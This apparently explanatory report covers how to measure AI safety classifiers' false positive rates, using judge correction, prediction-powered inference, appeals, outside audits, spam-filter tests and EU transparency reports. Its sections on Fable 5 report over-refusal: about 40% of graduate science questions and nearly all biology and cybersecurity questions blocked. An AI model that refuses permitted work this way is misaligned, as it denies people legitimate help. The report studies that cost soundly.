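If reviewers make no mistakes and flags are independent, labeling a random sample of about 41 of a month's 15,000 flags is enough to measure the FPR to within a fifth of its value. Getting the same precision from a proxy set would take about 274,000 harmless prompts, because only one in 2,900 would trigger the classifier. In practice a developer should label several hundred flags, since flags cluster and the share that are false can vary a lot between subjects.

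*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) gives an example of such variation. The researchers used a language model to label chat messages, and two of them then read every message that the model had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages marked as suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked as violent, so 15% of the marks were false in the first category and 38% in the second. The combined rate of 29% is too high for the suicidal category and too low for the violent one.

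Human labels aren't perfect either. In the same study, three people labeled each message in a validation sample, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose two reviewers label 200 flags. They agree that 126 were harmless and 54 harmful, and they disagree about the other 20, perhaps because the policy is vague about dual-use work. Between 63% and 73% of the flags were therefore false. Labeling more flags won't narrow that range, but clearer instructions or an expert to settle disputes might.

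### Searching for missed harm

Labels on flagged requests give no information about the harmful requests that the classifier let through, so estimating the TPR requires labels for unflagged requests. In the running example, only 50 of the 999,500 unflagged requests are harmful. A random sample of 4,000 unflagged requests would contain no harmful ones about 80% of the time. Measuring the number of misses to within 20% would take about 1.9 million labels.

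Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has a similar problem when it measures how often people see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes its solution. Every day, Pinterest draws a sample that favors items with more views and higher risk scores from its safety models. It then weights each sampled item by one divided by its selection probability. An item that was ten times as likely to be selected counts a tenth as much, so the extra risky items don't inflate the estimate. Poor risk scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. In three policy areas, violations were 6 to 11 times as common in these samples as in samples selected by views alone.

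An AI developer could do the same with its classifier's scores. Suppose 40 of the 50 harmful requests the classifier missed are among the 10,000 unflagged requests with the highest scores, and the other 10 are among the remaining 989,500. Reviewers label 2,000 requests from each group. They usually find about 8 harmful requests in the high-scoring group and none in the low-scoring group. Each of the 8 represents 5 requests, so the estimate is about 40. About one time in 50, they also find a harmful request in the low-scoring group. It represents 495 requests, so the estimate rises to about 535. The estimates average out to the true number, 50, over many samples, but any single estimate is unreliable if the classifier gives some attacks low scores.

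A language model labels Pinterest's samples, up to 100,000 items a day. Before Pinterest launches a metric, the model and its instructions must meet a quality standard on a "gold set" that policy experts have labeled. Afterwards, people check a random subsample of the daily items, and the team repeats the test on new gold sets in case the model, the policy or the content has changed. Dobi and colleagues report that the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy, at around 5% of the cost per label. The model is separate from the systems that enforce the rules, as a safety classifier's judge should be.

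Pinterest monitors the labeling model's error rates but generally doesn't correct its published estimates for them. This is reasonable for following trends, since a constant error doesn't create a false rise or fall, but it is riskier for absolute levels. If 0.1% of views went to violating content and the model wrongly marked another 0.1%, the estimate would be twice the true figure. The same problem would be severe in a search for missed requests. A judge that wrongly labeled 1% of harmless requests as harmful would mark about 20 in each sample of 2,000, and after weighting these would look like 10,000 missed attacks. People would therefore have to check every request the judge marked as harmful, but in this example there would be only about 50.

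### Correcting a judge's errors

Among flagged requests, harmful and harmless ones are both common, so a judge's mistakes do less damage and are easier to correct. The standard correction has the same form as the earlier formula for estimating prevalence from a flag count. It comes from a 1978 paper by the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on estimating how common a disease is with an imperfect test. Let *p* be the share of flags that the judge calls harmless, *a* the share of harmless flags that it recognizes as harmless, and *b* the share of harmful flags that it wrongly calls harmless. The corrected false share is

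(*p* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

Suppose a judge calls 350 of the 500 flags harmless. Tests against human labels show that it recognizes 95% of harmless flags and 70% of harmful ones, so it wrongly clears the other 30%. The corrected share of harmless flags is (0.70 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or 61.5%. About 308 flags were therefore wrong, and the FPR is about 0.031%, not the 0.035% that the judge's uncorrected count would give. As a check, the judge would clear about 292 of the 308 harmless flags and 58 of the 192 harmful ones, for a total of 350.

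Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a judge's uncorrected estimate of a share is too high when the true share is low and too low when it is high. For this judge, the two kinds of mistake cancel when about 86% of flags are harmless. When fewer are harmless, the judge overstates that share and makes the classifier look worse than it is.

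Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. If the judge's rates of 95% and 70% were measured on 100 harmless and 100 harmful flags, the interval for the false share runs from 52% to 71%, which puts the FPR between 0.026% and 0.035%. The interval includes the judge's uncorrected false share of 70%, so 200 human labels are not quite enough to show that the correction was needed.

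The developer has to measure the judge's error rates on flagged prompts. A judge may recognize 99% of ordinary requests as harmless but only 85% of the harmless requests that a classifier flags, since these tend to look dangerous. If the developer used 99% in the formula when the true figure was 85%, it would estimate that 58% of flags were false instead of 73%.

If flags are clustered by user, the developer can again resample whole users to get the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combined this kind of resampling with the Rogan–Gladen correction. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers made the same point. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To calculate an interval, the researchers repeatedly resampled whole papers, drew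 new error rates at random to account for the uncertainty from the small test, and applied the correction each time.

### Combining many judge labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same two sets of labels differently. The judge labels all the flags, people label a random sample of them, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error on the sample from its overall result:

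false share = judge's share on all flags − (judge's share on the sample − people's share on the sample).

Suppose the judge calls 70% of a month's 15,000 flags harmless. In a random sample of 200, the judge calls 144 harmless (72%) and people call 126 harmless (63%). The judge's figure is 9 points too high on the sample, so the PPI estimate for the month is 70% minus 9 points, or 61%. The human labels alone would have given 63%, because the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of flags the judge calls harmless than the month as a whole.

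A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a number that depends on how well its labels match the human ones. Zero would ignore the judge, and one gives ordinary PPI. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for the random error of each method. If the true false share is 61.5% and the judge has the error rates above, the formulas give these margins for 200 human labels and 14,800 flags that only the judge has labeled:

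| Method | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 7.2 |
| PPI | 5.2 |
| PPI++ | 4.9 |

Rogan–Gladen does worse than using the human labels alone. It uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores how many of the sampled flags they mark as harmless. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller random error than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and PPI also did better in their simulations.

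PPI++ gives a modest gain here. With this judge, 200 human labels are as informative as about 377 would be without it. If the judge correctly identified 95% of harmless flags and 95% of harmful ones, the 200 labels would be as informative as about 950. A developer that can have people read a random sample of flags should therefore start with the human labels, and add a judge if it is accurate or if more human labels would be expensive.

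### Testing a limit with an imperfect judge

Sometimes a developer only needs to show that a rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical test for this. The paper is about the failure rate of language models, but the same method works for the share of flags that are false.

Suppose the developer wants to show that fewer than 70% of its flags are false. The test first calculates what share of flags the judge would label harmless if exactly 70% were false. A judge that labels 95% of harmless flags and 30% of harmful ones as harmless would give 0.95 × 70% + 0.30 × 30%, or 75.5%. The test then lowers this figure to allow for chance and for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. With 15,000 judge labels and 200 human ones, the allowance is about 3.5 points, so the developer passes if the judge labels fewer than 72% of flags harmless.

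Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of wrongly passing stays near a chosen level, such as 5%. They call this a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem includes an extra error that shrinks only as the samples grow. With a few dozen human labels, the true chance could be noticeably above 5%. They warn that their approximations may be imprecise when there are very few human labels or when failures are rare, and suggest using exact binomial limits in those cases.

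They also prove when the judge is worth using. Let *s* be the true false share and *L* the limit, with *a* and *b* as before. In large samples, the test with a judge is more likely to pass a classifier that deserves to pass than a test on the human labels alone if and only if

(*a* − *b*)² > [*L*² *a*(1 − *a*)/*s* + (1 − *L*)² *b*(1 − *b*)/(1 − *s*)] / [*s*(1 − *s*)].

In the example, the left side is 0.42 and the right side is 0.37, so the judge helps slightly. If the judge cleared 40% of harmful flags instead of 30%, the left side would fall to 0.30 and the right side would rise to 0.40, and the developer would do better without the judge.

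Feng and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and three public datasets. In two of the datasets, small language models classified toxic or hateful comments and a larger one judged the results, which is close to checking a safety classifier. The rate of wrong passes stayed at about 5%. As the theory predicts, the test did better than human labels alone when the judge was good and worse when the judge was poor. Tests based on PPI usually did better still. None did as well as an ideal test given the judge's exact error rates. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap", and more human labels reduce it.

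For most developers, PPI is better for getting an estimate, but the condition above is useful for choosing a judge. Feng and colleagues advise choosing the judge on separate data, because a developer that tries ten judges on the same human labels and keeps the best will overestimate its accuracy. In their tests, combining several versions of the judge's instructions gave better labels than either of two single versions.

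### A judge tested on public prompts

If nobody may read the flagged prompts, the developer has no human labels from the real traffic to compare with the judge's. The developer can instead test the judge on public prompts, then run it on the private ones and hope that its error rates are similar.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used language models to label about 1.1 million messages by topic, purpose and whether they were related to work. Software removed identifying details first, and no researcher saw the messages. To check the labels, the team compared the models' answers with human judgments on conversations from WildChat, the public chat dataset, and reported that the two correlated highly.

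According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the study, the check used only 149 conversations, and the human annotators often disagreed. Their kappa was 0.46 for topics and 0.13, little better than chance, for whether the user seemed satisfied with the response. With over a million messages, the random error in an estimated share is less than 0.1 percentage points. But if a model was right on 90% of 149 test conversations, its accuracy is uncertain by about 5 percentage points. The quality of the check, rather than the number of messages, therefore limits such a study's accuracy.

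WildChat also differs from the traffic the models later labeled. Only 4.2% of the ChatGPT messages were about programming, a much smaller share than in WildChat. This matters if the models label some subjects better than others. Accuracy may also differ between countries. A later study with the same title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), tested a model that sorted conversations into work, coursework and personal use. The model agreed with a human annotator on 84% of conversations from Nigeria and 94% from India. The gap could be chance, since there were only about 50 conversations from each country.

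A single agreement rate isn't enough to predict how a judge will perform elsewhere. Hicke and Tomlinson had a model label whether WildChat conversations had completed the user's task, then labeled 300 of them by hand, with equal numbers from each of the model's three answers. One of them agreed with the model on 39% of the sample, but on an estimated 81% after weighting the sample to match the real mix of answers in WildChat. Anthropic has reported agreement rates of 84% to 94% between people and its model Claude on several labels for emotional conversations. Rates like these would not be enough to correct a safety judge's results, because that requires separate error rates for harmless and harmful requests.

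Rogan–Gladen has an advantage over PPI because its separate error rates don't depend on the mix of harmless and harmful prompts. Suppose half of the public test prompts are harmless. The judge from the earlier example would call 62.5% of the test prompts harmless, which is 12.5 points too many. PPI would subtract those 12.5 points from the 70% of private flags that the judge called harmless, giving 57.5%. Rogan–Gladen would still give the right answer, 61.5%. Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason, even though its random error can be larger.

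But Rogan–Gladen fails if the error rates themselves change. Customers' attackers may disguise their requests better than the people who wrote the public prompts, and a specialist's harmless request may be harder to recognize. If the judge still calls 350 of the 500 private flags harmless, the corrected FPR depends on how well it does on those flags:

| Share of harmful flags the judge recognizes | FPR if it recognizes 85% of harmless flags | FPR if it recognizes 95% of harmless flags |
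|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.029% | 0.022% |
| 70% | 0.036% | 0.031% |
| 90% | 0.040% | 0.035% |

The highest estimate is less than twice the lowest. That range is narrow enough for a developer that wants to know whether its FPR is nearer 0.03% or 0.3%, and the flag count already rules out anything above 0.05%. The same uncertainty is a bigger problem when the developer compares two versions of a classifier, because the real difference between them may be smaller than the judge's error.

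Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that such comparisons can go badly wrong. The study measures a judge's quality by *a* − *b*, known as Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. *J* is also the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, so a low *J* magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates. When a model made by Mistral judged answers to biology questions, its *J* was 0.38 for answers from one language model and 0.09 for those from another. In a biology comparison, using the same judge error rates for both models confidently ranked the better model below the worse one. Two versions of a safety classifier may also flag different kinds of requests, so the developer should measure the judge's error rates separately on flags from each.

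To make the public test as realistic as possible, the developer can run the classifier on a large public chat log and have people label the prompts it flags. These prompts resemble the private flags more than ordinary prompts do, and a log of a million prompts should yield enough of them to measure the judge's error rates for the main subjects. The developer should still report a range like the one in the table. If a few customers agree to label random samples of their own flags, the developer can compare those labels with the judge's to check whether the error rates carried over, at least for those customers.

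### Appeals and "not spam" buttons

Users can supply labels too. A person whose request was blocked may appeal, and someone who finds a legitimate email in the spam folder can press a "not spam" button. These labels cost the developer little and come from people who know what they were trying to do, but the people who respond are not a random sample.

Suppose the example service's 500 flags fall on 500 different users, of whom 50 appeal and 40 win. As with appeals against OpenAI's alerts, these outcomes only loosely limit the share of flags that were false. If the appeals were decided correctly, that share is anywhere from 8% to 98%, and the FPR is from 0.004% to 0.049%.

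The 80% success rate is a good estimate of the false share only if wrongly and correctly flagged users were equally likely to appeal. If wrongly flagged users were three times as likely to appeal, the false share would be 57%. If correctly flagged users were twice as likely to appeal, perhaps because attackers had more to gain from getting through, it would be 89%. We can't tell from the appeals alone how likely each group was to appeal.

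A "not spam" button is quicker to use than an appeal, so more people may respond. But they can press it only if they notice the mistake, and many people rarely look in their spam folder. If the service rejects a message before delivery, the recipient can't report the mistake this way. Spammers can also press the button from accounts they control. An AI service could put a similar button on the notice that tells users about a fallback, but users wouldn't see it when a coding agent runs unattended. Many who did see it would rephrase the request instead of pressing the button.

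User reports of harmful content that a system missed have similar gaps. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the prevalence that Pinterest measured by sampling. They point out that many harms go unreported and that people don't report content they were looking for.

Appeals become much more useful if the developer also reviews a random sample of the flags that nobody appealed. Suppose reviewers label 50 of the other 450 and find that 34, or 68%, were harmless. That implies about 306 wrong flags among the 450, and adding the 40 successful appeals brings the total to about 346, or 69% of all flags. The margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the 50 extra labels narrow the range of plausible values from 90 points to about 22.

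Even without a random sample, appeals can reveal kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to test. Ten successful appeals from veterinarians in a week would be a good reason to add veterinary questions to the proxy set. A sudden rise in successful appeals after an update is also a useful warning, unless the developer has just made appealing easier. Appeals can also get wrongly blocked users back to work.

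## Checking a developer's figure from outside

When a developer labels its own flags, or asks its customers to, everyone else has to trust the result. Regulators and journalists who want to check it can't sample the traffic, but they can send their own prompts, collect logs from willing users, get the developer to run an agreed test on its logs, or use figures it must publish by law. Researchers who tested spam filters had the same problem twenty years ago, because almost nobody would hand over their email.

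### Testing through an ordinary account

Anyone with an account can send harmless prompts and count the blocks, without the developer's cooperation. At a cent per prompt, sending the 6,000 prompts needed to rule out an FPR above 0.05% would cost $60, so most of the expense is in finding or writing them.

An outside tester's measured false positive rate applies only to prompts like the ones tested, so this check works best for claims about one kind of request. Suppose a developer says that its classifier flags 1% of harmless security questions, and a tester finds that it flags 60 of 300, or 20%. Chance can't explain a difference that large, so the developer would have to show that the tester's questions were unusual or that the developer's policy forbids them.

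A tester who reads only the answers can undercount blocks. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when the programming tool Claude Code passed a flagged prompt from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, it recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the answer. Published counts can also be hard to interpret. The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone, 17.6% on those diverted to Opus, and 22.0% overall, which implies that only about 15% of tasks were diverted. The two figures may count different events, but the article doesn't specify what each one counts.

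A developer could cheat by exempting well-known benchmark questions, or by relaxing the classifier for accounts it recognizes as belonging to testers. Using new prompts and several ordinary accounts makes this harder. But a service that retains prompts gets a copy of the test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its private questions on Fable 5 because of the rule on retaining prompts. Testers can hold back some prompts for the next round. If the classifier then flags a much smaller share of the old prompts than of the held-back ones, the developer has probably tuned it to the test.

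### Fable 5 on graduate science questions

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models' abilities, unintentionally measured Fable 5's over-blocking when it published two sets of scores for the model. For one set, it retried refused questions on Opus 4.8, and for the other it counted every refusal as a wrong answer. On the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, the first method gave the 93.18% mentioned earlier and the second gave 55.56%, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

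The two scores put limits on how many questions Fable 5 refused. They differ by 37.6 percentage points, and Opus must have correctly answered that share of the questions after Fable 5 refused them, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.6%. Fable 5 answered 55.56% correctly itself, so it refused at most 44.4%. The earlier estimate of roughly 40% assumes that Opus got about 93% of the refused questions right.

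Published exam questions are of little use to an attacker, so nearly all of Fable 5's refusals to answer them were false positives if the reference label depends on content. The refusals were also partly deliberate, because Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The safeguards would have interrupted someone working through graduate-level science problems in June 2026 on about two questions in five.

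How much a 40% refusal rate on GPQA questions would add to the service's overall false positive rate (FPR) depends on how common such questions are among harmless requests. If they made up 0.2% of those requests, they would add 0.08 percentage points. If they made up 2%, they would add 0.8 points. The benchmark can't show the actual share, because its questions don't come from users' requests. Vals AI's overall index, which covers many kinds of work, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. On the tests that make up another evaluator's index, about 8% of tasks fell back to Opus, most of them science questions.

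The GPQA result also predates the August update to the biology classifier, so it applies to a version of the classifier that Anthropic has since replaced. Repeating the test would show how much the update helped with questions of this kind.

### Logs donated by users

An outsider can measure a rate on real traffic by recruiting a panel of users who agree to share their logs. Software on each user's computer would record every request and whether the service blocked it or switched models, and reviewers would label the flagged requests. A panel of 1,000 people who each sent 20 requests a day would produce 600,000 requests in 30 days. At the example service's rates, the classifier would flag about 300 of these, 210 of them wrongly. If the flags were independent, that would be enough to measure the panel's FPR to within about 14%, though clustering would widen the margin.

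Paying 1,000 people $50 each would cost $50,000, and protecting the logs would cost more. Requests often contain other people's information, such as a colleague's report, so users should be able to delete text before sharing it. The software should still count the deleted requests and record whether each was flagged, because otherwise the results would leave out the most sensitive false alarms.

Unlike the developer's own reviewers, a panel's organizers can ask people what they were trying to do. A penetration tester, for example, could show a contract. But lawyers, hospital staff and employees of most large companies couldn't share their work, so the panel would provide little evidence about them. People who have just had a request blocked may also be especially likely to join, so the organizers should invite people at random instead of advertising on forums where users complain about the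 classifier. Random invitations also make it harder for the developer to fill the panel with satisfied customers, or for critics to join and send prompts they know will be blocked.

### Testing spam filters on private mail

A tester can send a test to the people who hold private data instead of collecting the data. The Spam Track at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US government program for evaluating search and text software, did this from 2005 to 2007. In the first year, described in Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, twelve groups submitted 44 filters, and the organizers added nine versions of open-source filters. The groups ran their own filters on a public collection of mail. The owners of three private collections ran the filters on their own mail and returned only the results.

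Each filter had to work with a shared test program, which gave it one message at a time in chronological order. The filter returned a verdict and a score, and the program then told it the correct answer, as if a user had corrected every mistake immediately. The program calculated the share of legitimate mail that the filter flagged, which is its FPR, and the share of spam that it missed. Here are the FPRs of four filters:

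| | Public mail | Mr. X | S. B. | T. M. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate messages | 39,399 | 9,038 | 6,231 | 150,685 |
| ijsSPAM2 | 0.23% | 1.52% | 0.16% | 0.36% |
| crmSPAM2 | 0.62% | 1.50% | 0.30% | 0.21% |
| lbSPAM2 | 0.51% | 1.63% | 0.03% | 0.29% |
| Bogofilter | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.00% | 0.11% |

The same filter could have very different error rates for different people. ijsSPAM2 wrongly flagged Mr. X's legitimate mail more than nine times as often as S. B.'s. Its average FPR also depends on whether each message or each person counts equally. Pooling all the private messages gives 0.42%, which mostly reflects T. M., who supplied 91% of the legitimate mail. Weighting each person equally gives 0.68%.

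Bogofilter has the lowest FPRs in the table partly because of its threshold. It missed 7% of Mr. X's spam and 73% of S. B.'s. To compare the filters at the same FPR, TREC also calculated how much spam each would miss if its threshold were set to flag 0.1% of legitimate mail. On Mr. X's mail, Bogofilter would miss 3.9% and ijsSPAM2 9.7%, so Bogofilter was still better. On the public mail, ijsSPAM2 was better, missing 1.8% to Bogofilter's 3.4%. An AI developer can also get a low FPR by choosing a threshold that lets most attacks through, so an outsider should ask for the TPR at the same threshold.

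Labeling Mr. X's mail accurately took several rounds. The first labels came from the spam filter he had used and the mistakes he had reported to it. Cormack and Lynam then ran other filters and had a person recheck every message on which a filter disagreed with the current label. By the end, they had relabeled 421 messages from legitimate to spam and only 8 from spam to legitimate. With the original labels, a perfect filter would have appeared to have an FPR of about 4.5%, because each of the 421 would have counted as a false positive. User feedback alone was therefore far too inaccurate to measure filters with error rates below 1%.

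The public collection combined about 43,000 messages from the energy company Enron, released during a federal investigation, with about 50,000 newer spam messages that the organizers had altered to look as if Enron's staff had received them. In a preliminary analysis, results on the public collection differed from those on the private collections no more than the private results differed from each other, although the organizers had expected a large difference. This is encouraging for anyone who has to use a proxy set, but it isn't a strict test, because the private results varied so much.

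The method prevents participants from tuning a filter to mail they can't see, but it has other limits. TREC barred the filters from using the internet, so the results don't reflect the live blacklists that many commercial filters rely on. The tests were also a lot of work for the owners of the mail, with one filter taking 22 days to process Mr. X's 49,086 messages. Three people can't represent everyone who uses email, and the next year's private collections contained new mail from two of the same three, according to Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2007). Under Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2007 Spam (and Email) Track Guidelines*, the coordinators were to run the filters on private data without the participants.

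A bank or hospital could test an open-weight safety classifier in the same way, by running it on its own logs and returning only the counts. This would be much harder for a safeguard with a probe, like Fable 5.1's, because Anthropic would have to send the customer the model as well.

### Virus Bulletin's tests

A tester can also use data it already has the right to read. *Introducing VB anti-spam testing* (Grooten, 2009) described a plan for Virus Bulletin, a British company that tests security products, to use its own incoming mail. It would send a copy of each message to all the filters at the same time and accept their verdict if they agreed. Otherwise, the employee who had received the message would label it without seeing the verdicts, or mark it as unclassifiable, which would exclude it from the results.

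Counting a message as spam because every filter blocked it saves a lot of labeling, but it hides mistakes that all the filters share. If they all blocked a legitimate message, the test would not count it as a false positive. Labeling AI prompts by a vote among several safety classifiers would have the same flaw.

Virus Bulletin used to test spam filters with its employees' mail, but its *VBSpam methodology* says that legitimate messages now come from email discussion lists and newsletters. These messages are easier to share with the companies whose products block them, but they probably include few of the invoices, contracts and personal letters that people would most regret losing. Virus Bulletin also discards some suitable messages because it doesn't have time to review them all.

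In the June 2026 test, nine of the eleven products in the public results blocked none of the 1,177 legitimate messages, which *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) reports as an FPR of 0.00%. By the rule of three, each of those products could still have had an FPR of 0.25%, and more if messages from the same discussion list tend to be blocked together. The other two products blocked 2 messages (0.17%) and 39 (3.31%). The test can distinguish the worst product from the rest but can't rank the best nine.

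Virus Bulletin's higher award, VBSpam+, requires zero false positives on these messages. A product with a true FPR of 0.1% would meet that condition about 31% of the time, so a product can gain or lose the award by luck. Microsoft's *Why you need large data sets to measure yourself effectively* similarly argues that if a filter has an FPR of one in 250,000, as some advertise, a test on 2,500 legitimate messages would have only a 10% chance of finding a false positive. The correct figure is 1%, which strengthens the argument.

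Half of the products in the June 2026 test took part privately, so their results are unpublished. A company that chooses public testing normally can't withdraw once the official test has started, which stops it from hiding a bad result after seeing it, although companies can still avoid the public test altogether. Outside the official test periods, participating companies receive weekly feedback with copies of the messages their products misjudged. This helps them fix real faults, but it may also let them tune a product to the discussion lists in the test. An earlier version of Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam methodology* says the participating companies were the test's only source of funding, which gives the tester a financial reason to keep them satisfied.

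### Agreed code on the developer's logs

If a classifier can't leave the developer's machines, an auditor can write test code for the developer's staff to run on the developer's logs without showing the auditor any prompts. The two sides first agree on the classifier version, the labeling instructions and the counts that the code will return. Running code on the logs is the only outside method that can cover nearly all the traffic. It is probably the most expensive, because engineers have to adapt the code to the developer's systems and someone has to measure the LLM judge's error rates.

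If the developer runs the code itself, it could change the code or repeat the test until it gets a result it likes. A secure enclave largely removes the first problem by proving which code ran. But it can't prove that the logs it receives are complete. A developer could leave out a customer or a week that would make the figure worse, and the code would still run correctly on the remaining data.

The auditor can check for missing data by sending requests through ordinary accounts during the test period and later using the code to search the logs for them. If 20 of these requests were flagged and the developer deleted a fifth of all flags at random, the chance that all 20 would remain is about 1%. The auditor would not notice if the developer deleted only biology flags, unless some of the auditor's requests were about biology. The check also fails if the developer recognizes the auditor's accounts.

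The developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the prompts, but it would no longer match the logs if anyone changed them. The auditor could then choose which days to test after the developer had published the fingerprints. This doesn't work under zero data retention, because there are no logs to fingerprint.

### Error rates required by law

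The European Union's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to publish reports on their content moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated systems. Most platforms must report once a year, and those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months. Anyone can use the reports for free, but a platform can still influence its figures by deciding what to measure.

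*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) explains that the requirement is ambiguous because it doesn't specify a formula, what counts as a correct decision, or which content to test. In the usual technical sense, accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct. This is a poor measure when violations are rare. In the running example, the classifier makes 400 mistakes in a million requests, so its accuracy is 99.96%. A classifier that never flagged anything would make only 200 mistakes and have an accuracy of 99.98%.

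Wei and colleagues use a simple filter, which removed online comments containing certain words, to show that high accuracy can hide many errors. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, but it found only 33% of toxic comments, and more than 40% of the comments it removed were not toxic.

They propose that platforms report precision (the share of removed content that broke the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking content that was removed, or the TPR). They argue that this interpretation fits the law's purpose, because low precision interferes with freedom of expression and low recall leaves people exposed to discrimination. A platform can estimate precision by labeling a random sample of removals. To estimate recall, they recommend grouping the remaining content by risk score and sampling from each group, as in the earlier search for missed requests. In their simulations, the best version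 of this method required up to 50% fewer labels than simple random sampling.

The choice of test content would still matter. When the method was applied to personal attacks on Reddit, estimated recall ranged from 10% in a politics forum to 84% in a legal advice forum. These figures are upper limits because the calculation assumed that moderators had removed only personal attacks.

Precision and recall don't give the false positive rate (FPR) on their own. A precision of 96% means 4% of removals were wrong, but the FPR also depends on how much harmless content the system examined. Wei and colleagues note that the four basic counts (correct and incorrect removals, and correct and incorrect decisions to leave content up) are enough to calculate any of these measures. A law meant to reveal FPRs should require those counts.

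In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy criticizes the Digital Services Act for relying mostly on counts that don't show whether moderation decisions were right. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed about the same, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that wrongful removals increased, but appeals alone can't show what share of removals were wrong. In 2019, experts commissioned by Facebook recommended that it publish precision and recall. Davy says it still hadn't done so voluntarily more than six years later.

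### What the platforms reported

The EU has since standardized the reports. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* required platforms to start collecting data in the new format on July 1, 2025, with the first reports due in early 2026. The templates cover accuracy, precision and recall, overall and by language. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first reports from eight large platforms.

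If the three measures come from the same test set and have their usual meanings, an outsider can work out what share of the test content broke the rules:

violating share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 + recall/precision − 2 × recall).

The FPR on the test set is then

FPR = violating share × recall × (1/precision − 1) / (1 − violating share).

These formulas give very different results for different platforms:

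| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied violating share | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | at most 1% | at most 0.03% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% | 0.0003% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | 75% | 0.6% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% | 11% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% | 62% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible | impossible |

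Facebook and TikTok evidently chose their test content differently. Facebook's accuracy can round to 100% with a recall of only 52% if nearly everything in its test set was allowed, as it would be in a sample of all posts. TikTok's figures imply that nearly everything in its test set broke the rules, as might happen if it tested only videos that its systems had already flagged. Rounding alone means that the implied FPR of 62% could be anywhere above about 40%. The few harmless videos in such a test would also be mostly borderline, so the figure doesn't show that TikTok flags most harmless videos.

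Snapchat's reported precision (94%), recall (95%) and accuracy (84%) can't all come from one test set, because that precision and recall would make accuracy at least about 89.6%. Snapchat may have averaged the measures across countries or calculated them on different content. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the original February report on April 1, 2026, so anyone who quotes the figures should say which version they come from.

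YouTube's automated system had an accuracy of 98.92%, but its recall implies that it caught only about one violation in 670. A system that removed nothing would have had almost exactly the same accuracy. For advertisements, which YouTube reported separately, recall was 99.96%.

The breakdowns were inconsistent too. Facebook and Instagram reported the measures for all 24 official EU languages, while X reported them for only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported them by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of content. These inconsistencies make it hard to find the languages in which automated systems make the most mistakes.

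Even the numbers of moderation decisions that platforms report need checking, although the European Commission says that the new format makes them easy to compare across platforms. Platforms also have to submit a record of each decision to a public database, and Trujillo and colleagues compared this database with the platforms' own reports. LinkedIn reported taking 4.01 million actions on its own initiative for violations of its terms, but the database contained only 0.15 million. For Facebook, the two totals differed by about 7%. The database can't be used to check precision, because it describes each decision without including the content.

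### What a checkable claim has to state

These cases suggest what a developer should publish along with a false positive rate. Here is how the example service could do it, with invented details:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | Share of harmless requests that the classifier blocked or sent to a fallback model |
| Policy version | Written policy of May 2026, under which requests for working exploits are harmful even if the user is authorized |
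| Threshold | Version 3 of the classifier, at the threshold used for the whole period |
| Period | June 1 to 30, 2026 |
| Population | All 30 million requests through the app and the API, apart from the exclusions |
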